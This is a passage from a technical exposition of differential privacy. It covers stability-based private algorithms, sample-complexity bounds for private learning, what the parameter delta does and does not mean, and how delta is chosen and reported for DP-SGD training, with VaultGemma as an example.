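Suppose a hospital wants to publish its most common diagnosis, and 500 patients have influenza while 460 have asthma. About 40 patients would have to leave or join before the answer could change, so the test is almost certain to pass and the hospital publishes "influenza" exactly. Any answer that would stay the same after 17 changes passes at least 99% of the time, however many diagnoses are possible. By the packing argument, a pure algorithm needs more patients as the list of diagnoses grows.

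The test can also pass by mistake. Suppose D has 100 influenza patients and 99 asthma patients, and D′ has one influenza patient fewer. The hospital breaks ties alphabetically, so the answer is "influenza" on D and "asthma" on D′. Both datasets are at distance 0, so the test should fail on both. But Laplace noise exceeds 11.5 with probability ½ · e^(−11.5), or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If that happens on D, the hospital publishes "influenza", an answer it can never publish on D′.

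No better test can bring this probability to zero, because a purely private test that passes with positive probability on some dataset must also pass with positive probability on D. When it does, the exact answer distinguishes D from D′ with certainty. The method is therefore useful only if δ is above zero. Purification can sometimes remove the δ afterwards, but the resulting method occasionally gives a random answer.

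Another limitation is that the distance to instability is often hard to compute. It is easy to compute for the median and the most common value, but for a trained model it would mean working out how the training result changes under every possible set of edits to the data. Dwork and Roth describe a method by Smith and Thakurta that avoids this computation. It runs the analysis on many random subsamples, takes the most common result, and tests how far that result leads the runner-up. This works for any analysis that usually gives the same result on a subsample as on the full data. When used to choose among models, it multiplies the number of records needed by about log(1/δ)/ε, regardless of the number of models.

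The constants in the theorem are large, though. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with a million records, each subsample holds about 0.14% of the data and the algorithm runs the analysis about 14 million times. The algorithm is also hard to apply to neural networks, because two training runs on different subsamples practically never end with the same weights. PATE, in which separately trained models vote on labels, avoids this problem by comparing predictions instead of weights.

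### Learning yes/no rules

Stability also helps with classification. In a class of rules that each label every input yes or no, one unknown rule labels random examples from an unknown distribution. A learner receives these examples and succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a rule that errs on at most a fraction α of new examples. A private learner must also satisfy differential privacy. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Private Learning and Sanitization*, point out that it has to be accurate only on typical samples but private on every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that no rule in the class fits. A proper learner must output a rule from the class, while an improper learner may output any rule.

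Without privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a class C of rules is proportional to its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. If C is finite, a purely private learner can use the exponential mechanism to sample a rule with probability proportional to e^(εs/2), where s is the number of examples that the rule labels correctly. This learner needs on the order of log|C| examples.

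**Point functions.** A point function gives the label yes to exactly one of 2^d inputs, such as the serial number of the only faulty device. The class of point functions has VC dimension 1, so a non-private learner needs only a few examples. A pure proper learner needs on the order of d examples, because of the packing argument. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (Joseph, 2020) describes how an improper learner avoids this bound by choosing from a small set of rules drawn at random before seeing the data. Suppose each random rule gives every input the label yes with probability 1/20. With 200 such rules, the chance is over 99% that at least one labels the special input yes and errs on at most 10% of examples. The exponential mechanism then chooses among 200 rules instead of 2^d, so the number of examples no longer depends on d. The drawback is that the chosen rule is wrong on a great many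 inputs, though most of them are rare.

With δ above zero, a proper learner can also avoid the dependence on d. The learner of Beimel and colleagues counts how often each input appears with the label yes. In a correctly labelled sample, only the special input can have that label, so its lead over every other input equals its count. If that lead passes the stability test, the learner outputs the matching point function. If not, the special input is probably rare, and a random point function is accurate enough. By their formula, about 1,200 examples suffice for α = 0.1, a 90% chance of success, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of d.

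This advantage is small for realistic d. With 64-bit serial numbers, the exponential mechanism needs about 930 examples to keep the error on the training sample below 10%. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d, so the approximate learner is clearly better only for much longer inputs.

**Thresholds.** A threshold rule gives the label yes to every input up to a cut-off in an ordered set X, such as all blood pressures below some value. Many cut-offs may fit the data equally well, and one record can change which of them fit, so there may be no single stable answer to release. Beimel and colleagues solve the problem indirectly:

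1. Privately find a length J such that some interval of length J contains many examples of both labels, but no interval half as long does.
2. Cut X into blocks of length 2J, and cut it a second time with the blocks shifted by J. In at least one of the two divisions, the interval lies inside a single block.
3. The labels switch only once, so no other block in that division contains both labels. A stability test can therefore release the block exactly.
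4. Divide the block into four equal parts. At least one of the five edges is a good cut-off, and the exponential mechanism picks one.

Finding J is a similar problem with far fewer candidates, so the algorithm calls itself repeatedly. The number of examples it needs then depends on log*|X|, which is how many times you must take the logarithm, starting from |X|, to reach 1 or less. In base 2, log* is 5 for both 2⁶⁴ and 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

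Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, nearly settled how many records are needed to learn thresholds under approximate privacy. Beimel and colleagues' upper bound was of order 8^(log*|X|). Later work reduced it to 2^(log*|X|) and then (log*|X|)^1.5, and Cohen and colleagues reached log*|X| up to smaller factors. A lower bound of the same order holds even for improper learners. Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, proved the first such lower bound, for proper learners. Joseph explains their proof as a chain of hard problems, in which the problem for k records uses a domain exponentially larger than the one for k − 1 records. On an infinite ordered domain, thresholds are not privately learnable even with δ above zero.

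Under pure privacy, learning thresholds requires on the order of log|X| examples. Feldman and Xiao (2015) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* that even improper learners need this many. The table compares the number of examples needed for three classes, with accuracy and ε fixed and constants dropped. The last row is for lines in a plane of p × p points, where each rule labels the points on one line "yes".

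| Class | No privacy | Pure, proper | Pure, improper | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions on 2^d inputs | constant | d | constant | log(1/δ) |
| Thresholds on an ordered set X | constant | log\|X\| | log\|X\| | about log*\|X\| |
| Lines in a p × p plane | constant | log p | log p | log(1/δ) |

Learning lines gives the clearest separation between pure and approximate privacy. In the plane over the integers modulo a prime p, a pure learner needs more examples as p grows, even if it may output a hypothesis that is not a line. Under approximate privacy, the number of examples needed does not depend on p. Two distinct points determine a line, so once the sample contains enough distinct points on the line, changing one example does not change the answer.

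### Littlestone dimension

Feldman and Xiao proved that a pure learner for any class, proper or not, needs a number of examples at least on the order of the class's Littlestone dimension. Their bound for thresholds is a special case. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when the learner must predict each label before seeing it and some rule in the class fits all the labels. For thresholds it is about log₂|X|, because the adversary can always ask about the middle of the remaining range and declare the prediction wrong.

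Their proof translates learning into communication. Alice knows a rule, Bob knows an input, and Alice sends Bob one message from which he must work out the label with probability at least 2/3. If both see the same random coin flips, the number of bits she needs equals, up to constants, the number of examples a pure learner needs. For lines, the Littlestone dimension is 2, but Alice needs on the order of log p bits, so a small Littlestone dimension does not guarantee that a pure learner needs few examples.

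Researchers proved, in two steps completed in 2020, that a class is learnable under approximate privacy with δ above zero exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite. Their first general learner needed a number of examples doubly exponential in L. Moran and Yan (2026) reduced this to order L log L in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, using a variant of the exponential mechanism that builds its list of candidate rules from the sample. A candidate may therefore be on the list for one dataset and missing for its neighbour. The mechanism gives extra weight to simpler candidates so that the total probability of choosing a candidate missing from the neighbour's list is below δ.

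Thresholds need far fewer than L log L examples, and several researchers conjectured that the same would hold for every class with a small VC dimension. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, disproved this with classes of VC dimension 2 that need on the order of L log L examples, for ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1), where n is the number of examples. Each example in their construction shows one set from a hidden chain of L − 2 nested sets, and an accurate learner would make it possible to name an element of the largest set. Without the examples from the level where that element first enters the chain, there are more than L³ equally likely candidates for the missing set, and no element is new in more than one of them. Those examples can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most a factor exponential in their number, so every level needs on the order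 of log L examples.

### What carries over to neural networks

Gaussian noise makes every output possible on every dataset, so DP-SGD needs δ for a different reason than the stability methods do. The stability methods matter more for the steps around training, such as selecting a vocabulary or choosing which categories to include in synthetic data.

The learning theorems cover the number of examples a learner needs, not its computing time. Moran and Yan do not claim that their learner is efficient, and *Private PAC Learning May Be Harder than Online Learning* shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that no general method turns efficient online learners into efficient private ones. Like the lower bounds for convex losses, the theorems concern the worst case rather than realistic data.

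We can learn little from these results about how much δ helps a large network. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) note in *Invited Open Problem* that every class is finite on a real computer, so the pure bound of order log|C| always applies. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings. The exponential mechanism would need about 440 million examples to bring the training error within ten percentage points of the best setting at ε = 1, and nobody knows how to sample from that many settings efficiently. The Littlestone dimension could be as high as 32 million, in which case Moran and Yan's bound would be no better than the pure one.

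The best-studied class that resembles part of a network is the halfspace, a linear decision boundary like that of a single artificial neuron. Feldman and Xiao show that pure privacy requires on the order of d²b examples for d features of b bits each, and the exponential mechanism needs about d²(b + log d). *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) gives an approximate learner that needs about d^2.5 + d^1.5 · 2^(log* L), where L is now the number of values that a feature can take. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 1,000 features of 32 bits require 42 million examples for the pure learner and 33 million for the approximate one. With more than about 2,000 such features, the pure learner's formula gives the smaller number. The known lower bound for approximate privacy is only of order d + log* L, so a much better approximate learner may still exist.

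## What delta does and does not mean

Most of the guarantees quoted so far have δ = 10⁻⁵. People often say that an algorithm with such a guarantee satisfies pure privacy with parameter ε, except with probability δ. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, part of the documentation for an open-source privacy library, calls this useful intuition but "not precisely correct". Wu's lecture notes *Approximate Differential Privacy* (2021) explain δ in this way, as the probability of a "total privacy failure", and *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) opens with a similar paraphrase.

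δ is not the probability that privacy fails, because the privacy loss can exceed ε with probability much greater than δ, and with Gaussian noise, an output whose loss exceeds ε usually reveals only slightly more than other outputs.

### Two mechanisms with the same guarantee

Suppose a hospital with a million patients picks ten of them at random and publishes their complete records. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, points out that this kind of release satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ equal to the fraction of records published, here 10⁻⁵. Replacing one patient's record can change the output only if that record is drawn, which happens with probability 10⁻⁵, so the probability of any event changes by at most 10⁻⁵. A guarantee with ε = 0 also holds at ε = 1, so the release satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP even though it always publishes ten patients'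 complete records.

*Almost differential privacy*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, describes a variant with the same parameters that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ. The harm is distributed differently, because with δ = 1/100,000, one release in 100,000 on average exposes everybody and the rest reveal nothing.

Suppose the hospital publishes only its number of diabetic patients, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3.73. This mechanism also satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP. Because Gaussian noise can produce any output on any dataset, the mechanism's privacy loss is always finite.

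Ana's loss in the raw-record release is 0 with probability 0.99999 and infinite otherwise, by a calculation in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022). The loss of the Gaussian count, by contrast, is normally distributed with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.27.

### The privacy profile

The full set of valid (ε, δ) pairs can distinguish these mechanisms, although a single pair cannot. A mechanism's privacy profile describes this set with a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.

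It follows from the definition of approximate privacy, which requires δ to be at least Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] for every event S. Each output o in S adds Pr[M(D) = o] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = o] to this difference, and that amount is positive exactly when the privacy loss L(o) exceeds ε. The difference is therefore largest when S contains all outputs with a loss above ε and no others. Because Pr[M(D′) = o] equals e^(−L(o)) · Pr[M(D) = o], the largest difference is

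δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))],

where E denotes the average over the outputs on D. The profile uses the pair of neighbouring datasets for which this is largest. Numerical accountants compute the same quantity for a whole training run. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) credits the name "privacy profile" to Balle and colleagues.

The formula gives every output with a loss above ε a weight between 0 and 1. An output that exceeds ε by 0.1 has a weight of about 0.1, one that exceeds it by 1 has a weight of 0.63, and one with infinite loss has a weight of 1. It follows that

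Pr[L = ∞] ≤ δ(ε) ≤ Pr[L > ε].

*Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) points out that the smallest valid δ for a given ε is a lower bound on the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The popular explanation treats δ as an upper bound on that probability.

The two-coin survey shows how much δ can differ from the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. If a respondent has the surveyed property, her privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, with probability 75%. At ε = 1, an answer with that loss counts toward δ with a weight of only 0.094, so δ is 0.75 × 0.094, or about 0.07. According to the popular explanation, her loss should exceed 1 in at most 7% of interviews. It exceeds 1 in 75% of them, though only by 0.10. *A Tail of Two Densities* (2019) proves the same point with a respondent who tells the truth 60% of the time.

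The table compares the profiles of the hospital's two mechanisms.

| ε | Ten raw records: δ | Gaussian count: δ | Gaussian count: probability that the loss exceeds ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0041 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

As ε grows, δ(ε) approaches the probability of an infinite loss, so a curve that falls to zero rules out infinite loss. δ(ε) stays at 10⁻⁵ for the raw records and falls towards zero for the Gaussian count. But at any ε below 1, the raw-record release has the smaller δ, so somebody who compared the mechanisms only at ε = 0.5 would conclude that publishing ten complete records is more private than publishing a noisy count. Kifer and colleagues criticize many articles for considering just one point on the curve.

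### How often Gaussian noise exceeds ε

*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the profile of the Gaussian mechanism exactly. For noise with standard deviation σ and a sensitivity of Δ,

δ(ε) = Φ(−εσ/Δ + Δ/(2σ)) − e^ε · Φ(−εσ/Δ − Δ/(2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The first term is the probability that the loss exceeds ε. The second term subtracts e^ε times the probability of the same outputs on the neighbouring dataset.

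The usual noise formula gives σ = 4.84 for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and sensitivity 1. With that much noise, the loss exceeds 1 with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the exact δ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The formula's δ is therefore about 240 times larger than necessary, and it fits the popular explanation that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Both results follow from how people usually prove such formulas. Wu's notes, for example, show that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, which is enough for approximate privacy but more than it requires.

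The explanation fails once the developer calibrates the noise exactly. At σ = 3.73 the exact δ is 10⁻⁵, but the probability that the loss exceeds 1 is about 1 in 6,200, or 16 times δ. When the loss does exceed 1, it averages only 1.07, so an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 2.9 instead of the permitted 2.7.

The usual formula can also give too little noise. Its proof assumes that ε is at most 1, but Zhao and colleagues list many studies that used it with larger values. At ε = 10 and a target δ of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ = 0.48. The exact δ for that σ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the claimed guarantee does not hold.

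Someone who knows only the values of ε and δ can still bound large losses. Saeidian and colleagues give the inequality

Pr[L > kε] ≤ δ/(1 − e^(−(k−1)ε))

for every whole number k of at least 2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the loss exceeds 2 with probability at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so δ does nearly limit the probability of a loss above 2ε. Saeidian and colleagues warn that doubling ε in this way is a real concession, because the guarantee weakens exponentially with ε. The inequality is also less useful when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the probability of a loss above 0.2 is 10.5 times δ.

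The limit never falls below δ, however large k is, because the raw-record release has an infinite loss with probability δ. But for the Gaussian count with σ = 3.73, the true probability of a loss above 2 is about 10⁻¹³, 100 million times smaller than the limit.

### A correct version of the popular explanation

The statement that pure privacy "fails with probability δ" becomes true if a hidden coin flip helps determine which runs count as failures, an idea Kifer and colleagues attribute to Bun and Steinke. Suppose the algorithm runs on D and its output has loss L. If L is at most ε, the run is not a failure. If L is above ε, the coin flip makes the run a failure with probability 1 − e^(ε−L). These probabilities are the weights in the privacy profile, so the overall failure probability is exactly δ(ε). The probability of getting any given output without a failure is then at most e^ε times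 the probability of that output on D′.

An output with a loss of 1.2 is a failure 18% of the time. With σ = 3.73, only about 6% of the runs whose loss exceeds 1 are failures, so a loss above 1 is about 16 times as likely as a failure.

*A Tail of Two Densities* extends the idea to both directions at once, with a proof that it credits to Murtagh and Vadhan. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when, for every pair of neighbours D and D′, there are two distributions P and Q such that:

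- no event is more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q, or the reverse;
- M(D) draws its output from P with probability at least 1 − δ, and from some other distribution otherwise;
- M(D′) does the same with Q.

This can also be expressed using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Replacing a distribution with another one at most δ of the time changes the probability of any event by at most δ. The output distributions on D and D′ are therefore each within δ of the corresponding distribution in a pair that satisfies the pure bound.

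The converse needs a smaller distance. Suppose M(D) is within τ of P and M(D′) is within τ of Q. For any event S, replacing M(D) with P adds at most τ, replacing P with Q introduces a factor of e^ε, and replacing Q with M(D′) adds at most e^ε · τ. The total slack is (1 + e^ε)τ, so the exact condition is that both distances are at most δ/(1 + e^ε), or about 0.27 · δ at ε = 1. At ε = 0, δ is the total variation distance between M(D) and M(D′), and the distribution halfway between them is δ/2 from each.

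M is not necessarily a pure algorithm with a rare bug. The coin exists only in the analysis, and P and Q can change from one pair of neighbours to another, so there may be no single pure algorithm that M approximates. Turning an approximate algorithm into a pure one takes additional randomisation.

### Probabilistic differential privacy

Machanavajjhala and colleagues introduced probabilistic differential privacy in 2008, which formalizes the popular explanation of δ as the probability that the ε bound fails. It requires the privacy loss to stay between −ε and ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This implies approximate privacy with the same parameters, but approximate privacy does not imply it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a count needs Gaussian noise with σ of about 4.45 to satisfy the probabilistic definition, roughly a fifth more than the 3.73 that approximate privacy requires.

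Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, give a conversion between the definitions. An algorithm with an (ε, δ) guarantee satisfies the probabilistic definition for any larger ε′, with

δ′ = δ(1 + e^(−ε′))/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, choosing ε′ = 2 gives δ′ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Choosing ε′ = 1.1 gives a larger δ′, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, because many outputs may have a loss just above 1.

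The probabilistic definition is easier to explain, but it lacks the post-processing property. Kifer and colleagues show this with a survey question asked twice. In the two-coin version, the respondent flips new coins for each answer. Her answers agree with probability 62.5%, in which case the loss is about 2.2 in size. Otherwise the loss is 0. If the interviewer deletes the second answer, the loss is always about 1.1 in size, so the probability that it is larger than 0.5 rises from 62.5% to 100%. By the probabilistic definition with ε = 0.5, deleting data has made the survey less private. Under the privacy profile, deleting the second answer lowers δ at ε = 0.5 from 0.46 to 0.34, as it should.

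Kifer and colleagues repair the definition by requiring the limit to hold after any computation on the output. They call the result probabilistically bounded differential privacy and show that it reduces to a condition on the yes-or-no tests an attacker might run on the output. If any such test returns "yes" more than e^ε times as often on D as on D′, it must return "yes" on D with probability at most δ.

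This repaired δ is larger than the other two. For the Gaussian count with σ = 3.73 at ε = 1, it is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁵ under approximate privacy and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the probability of a loss above 1. The same mechanism thus has three different "failure probabilities" at the same ε. The repaired value is the largest because the best such test accepts every output above a certain cut-off, which can include some outputs with a loss slightly below 1 when more revealing ones make up for them.

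### What an attacker can conclude

The Bayesian reading describes privacy by what an attacker believes after seeing the output. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), by Kasiviswanathan and Smith, formalizes this reading, and *Relations among different privacy notions* (2019) restates it as a set of games. In the real game, the algorithm runs on the true database. In game i, it runs on the same database with person i's record replaced by a fixed default. The attacker may start with any beliefs about the database, then sees an output and updates them by Bayes' rule. The algorithm is private if, for every person i, the attacker's final beliefs are nearly the same in the real game and game i.

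Under pure privacy, replacing one record with the default changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's probability for any statement about the database then differs between the two games by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This bound is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

Such a limit cannot hold for every output when δ is above zero, since an output may contain a raw record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that approximate privacy still has a Bayesian guarantee, but one that can fail with small probability. *A Tail of Two Densities* also credits them with extending the inequality for losses above 2ε to losses above any multiple of ε greater than 1.

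Sørensen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everyone in a dataset of fixed size except one person, and wants to know whether that person is Ana. If the privacy loss stays between −ε and ε and the attacker's initial probability is p, the final probability is at most p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)) and at least p/(p + (1 − p)e^ε). At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% ends between 27% and 73%.

If there is only one other candidate, a (1, 10⁻⁵) guarantee alone implies that an attacker's confidence stays between 12% and 88%, except with probability at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. For the Gaussian count with σ = 3.73, it stays within a narrower range, 27% to 73%, in all but about one run in 4,600. With the raw-record release, the attacker either learns nothing or becomes certain.

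The attacker usually has many candidates for the last person, and the proof excludes every output with an extreme privacy loss against any one of them. In simulations with the Gaussian mechanism, Sørensen and colleagues found that the limits on belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than this argument allows. The attacker averages over all the candidates, so an output that is extreme against one of them rarely changes the average by much.

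### Delta for groups

Under the generic bound for group privacy, the slack for a group of 12 records nearly reaches 1 when ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It grows this fast because the privacy profile is not an ordinary distance. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) notes that the quantity behind it violates the triangle inequality.

Some mechanisms reach this slack, including the best rule for publishing words from an unknown vocabulary. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that rule has a 0.13 probability of publishing a word typed by ten users, which is the generic slack for ten records. If those ten users leave, the probability is zero, so the rule's ten-record guarantee cannot have a smaller slack.

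Gaussian noise gives a much smaller slack than the generic bound. Ten patients can change the diabetes count by 10, so the exact formula applies with Δ = 10. The table compares the formula's result at σ = 3.73 with the generic slack, using ε = k for a group of k patients.

| Patients | ε | Generic slack | Gaussian count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 20 | above 1 | 0.11 |
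| 28 | 28 | above 1 | 0.46 |

The hospital can also keep δ at 10⁻⁵ for the group and let ε grow. Ten patients together then have a guarantee of about ε = 14.4, compared with ε = 10 under a pure mechanism with ε = 1 per patient. Gaussian noise protects large groups less well than a pure mechanism because its average loss grows with the square of the group size. For 28 patients, the average loss is above 28, the maximum loss the pure mechanism allows for a group of that size.

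### Is delta the probability of a catastrophe?

Canonne writes that the definition technically allows catastrophic failures, but that they cannot really happen with the algorithms in use. Kifer and colleagues at the Census Bureau say that most approximate mechanisms cannot have infinite loss, so they call the catastrophic reading of δ "not relevant". They are right about DP-SGD, because its Gaussian noise rules out infinite loss, with or without random batches, and the probability of a very large loss is far below δ.

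But some methods used in practice do have infinite loss. When a company publishes keyboard words whose noisy counts pass a threshold, δ is the probability that it publishes a surname only Ana typed. The truncated Laplace mechanism in Wu's notes can also have infinite loss. It limits the size of the noise so that no answer is wildly wrong. At ε = 1, a limit of about 11.4 gives δ = 10⁻⁵. If a hospital has 100 diabetic patients, the published count can be as high as 111.4, but with 99 patients it cannot exceed 110.4. A published count between these values proves that the hundredth patient is in the data. Wu describes this as trading a small chance of a very inaccurate answer for a small chance of one that compromises privacy.

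Even with these methods, a failure usually does much less damage than releasing a whole database would. The keyboard company exposes one word, and the hospital confirms one diagnosis to an attacker who already knows the other 99. δ does not measure how bad a failure is, which depends on what the output can contain.

*Almost differential privacy* accepts the pessimistic reading as a first approximation but argues that a tiny δ is tolerable anyway. It points to other risks, such as the chance of being struck by lightning in a lifetime, which it puts at around 10⁻⁴, and the chance that a bug or break-in exposes the data despite the mathematical guarantee. This argument is reasonable for a single person but weaker for a large dataset. With a million people, the raw-record release at δ = 10⁻⁵ exposes ten of them every time.

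An outsider who knows only ε and δ therefore has to allow for the worst mechanism that satisfies them, while someone who also knows the mechanism can calculate its privacy profile. A single reported δ may also combine both kinds of δ. Suppose a developer chooses a vocabulary from private text with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, trains a model with DP-SGD at the same δ and reports the sum, 10⁻⁵. Half of this is the chance of publishing a word that only one person typed, and the other half comes almost entirely from outputs whose privacy loss is slightly above ε.

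## Choosing and reporting delta when a model is trained

A DP-SGD run satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, so a developer has to choose δ before stating an ε. The usual rule is to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm can satisfy the guarantee while publishing δ·n raw records on average. At δ = 1/n, it can publish one complete record in every run.

### Conventions for δ and their price

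Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, note that many developers set δ to 1/n^c for some c above 1, while others make it cryptographically small, about the probability of guessing an encryption key. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy, who suggested either a fixed value of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ or one that depends on n, 1/(n·log n) or 1/√n.

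The table applies several conventions for δ to a dataset of a million records. The third column assumes an algorithm that publishes raw records with probability δ. The last column gives the exactly calibrated Gaussian noise for one release with ε = 1 and sensitivity 1.

| Convention | δ | People exposed on average | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 2.57 |
| 1/n | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 4.22 |
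| 1/n^1.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| 1/(n·log n) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07 | 4.74 |
| 1/n² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 6.56 |
| Cryptographically small, for example | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁴ | 11.1 |

The suggested δ of 1/√n is hard to defend because it is far above 1/n for any large dataset. The stricter conventions are practical. For a dataset of one million records, reducing δ from 1/n to 1/n², a factor of a million, raises the noise by 55%.

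The Gaussian noise required grows roughly with √log(1/δ). At ε = 1, lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ takes 41% more noise by the usual formula. Exact calibration needs less noise at both values, but the increase is larger, at 57% (σ rises from 3.73 to 5.87). The increase is smaller at the larger ε values common in deep learning. By Gomez and colleagues' conversions, going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ takes about 50% more noise at ε = 1 and 33% more at ε = 8. A developer can make up for this with larger batches, since the noise in an average gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size. No batch is large enough at δ = 0, because no finite σ satisfies pure differential privacy.

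### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released with open weights. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion such sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/n, which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. That would be worrying for an unknown algorithm, but it matters less for DP-SGD because Gaussian noise rules out infinite privacy loss and δ falls steeply as ε rises.

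A sequence is a narrower unit than a document or a person. Long documents span several sequences, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each repeated sequence as a separate record. By the generic group-privacy bound, the guarantee for seven copies of one sequence has ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The team also reused a tokenizer built without privacy, so the guarantee covers only the training of the weights.

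Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences, and averaging over so many shrinks the noise. Even across a billion parameters, the noise vector in the average gradient is only about 4% as long as the clipping norm. The model still scores well below a recent non-private model of the same size. The table gives percentage scores on three standard tests: school science questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and trivia.

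| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs on par with non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The gap is widest on trivia, plausibly because a model that can learn little from any one sequence will do poorly on facts that appear in only a few.

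*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models by FactScore, the share of factual claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%) and well below Gemma 3 (50.4%).

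To test VaultGemma for memorisation, the team gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages.

### Why ε values at different δ are not comparable

Developers tie δ to the size of the dataset, so published ε values often come with different δ values, and an algorithm with a smaller ε can be less private. Gomez and colleagues give the example of two Gaussian mechanisms, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first adds more noise and is more private, since its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is only about 5.7.

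### Trade-off curves

A single (ε, δ) pair also gives little information about how well an attack could work. Suppose an attacker sees the trained model and must decide whether Ana's record was in the training data. A false positive is a "yes" when her record was absent, and a false negative is a "no" when it was present. The trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate β that any attacker can achieve at each false positive rate α. Random guessing gives the straight line β = 1 − α, and a curve closer to that line means stronger privacy.

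An (ε, δ) guarantee limits β from below. Applied to the event that the attacker answers "yes", the definition gives 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ. Applied to "no", it gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ. Together these mean

β ≥ max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)).

For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this bound allows a strong attack, with both error rates at 12%. But *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* explains that a mechanism satisfies all the pairs on its privacy profile at once, and that taking the highest of their lower bounds at each α gives the mechanism's true curve. If the mechanism is Gaussian, an attacker with a 12% false positive rate detects at most 25% of the people in the data, whereas the single pair allows 88%.

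### Gaussian differential privacy

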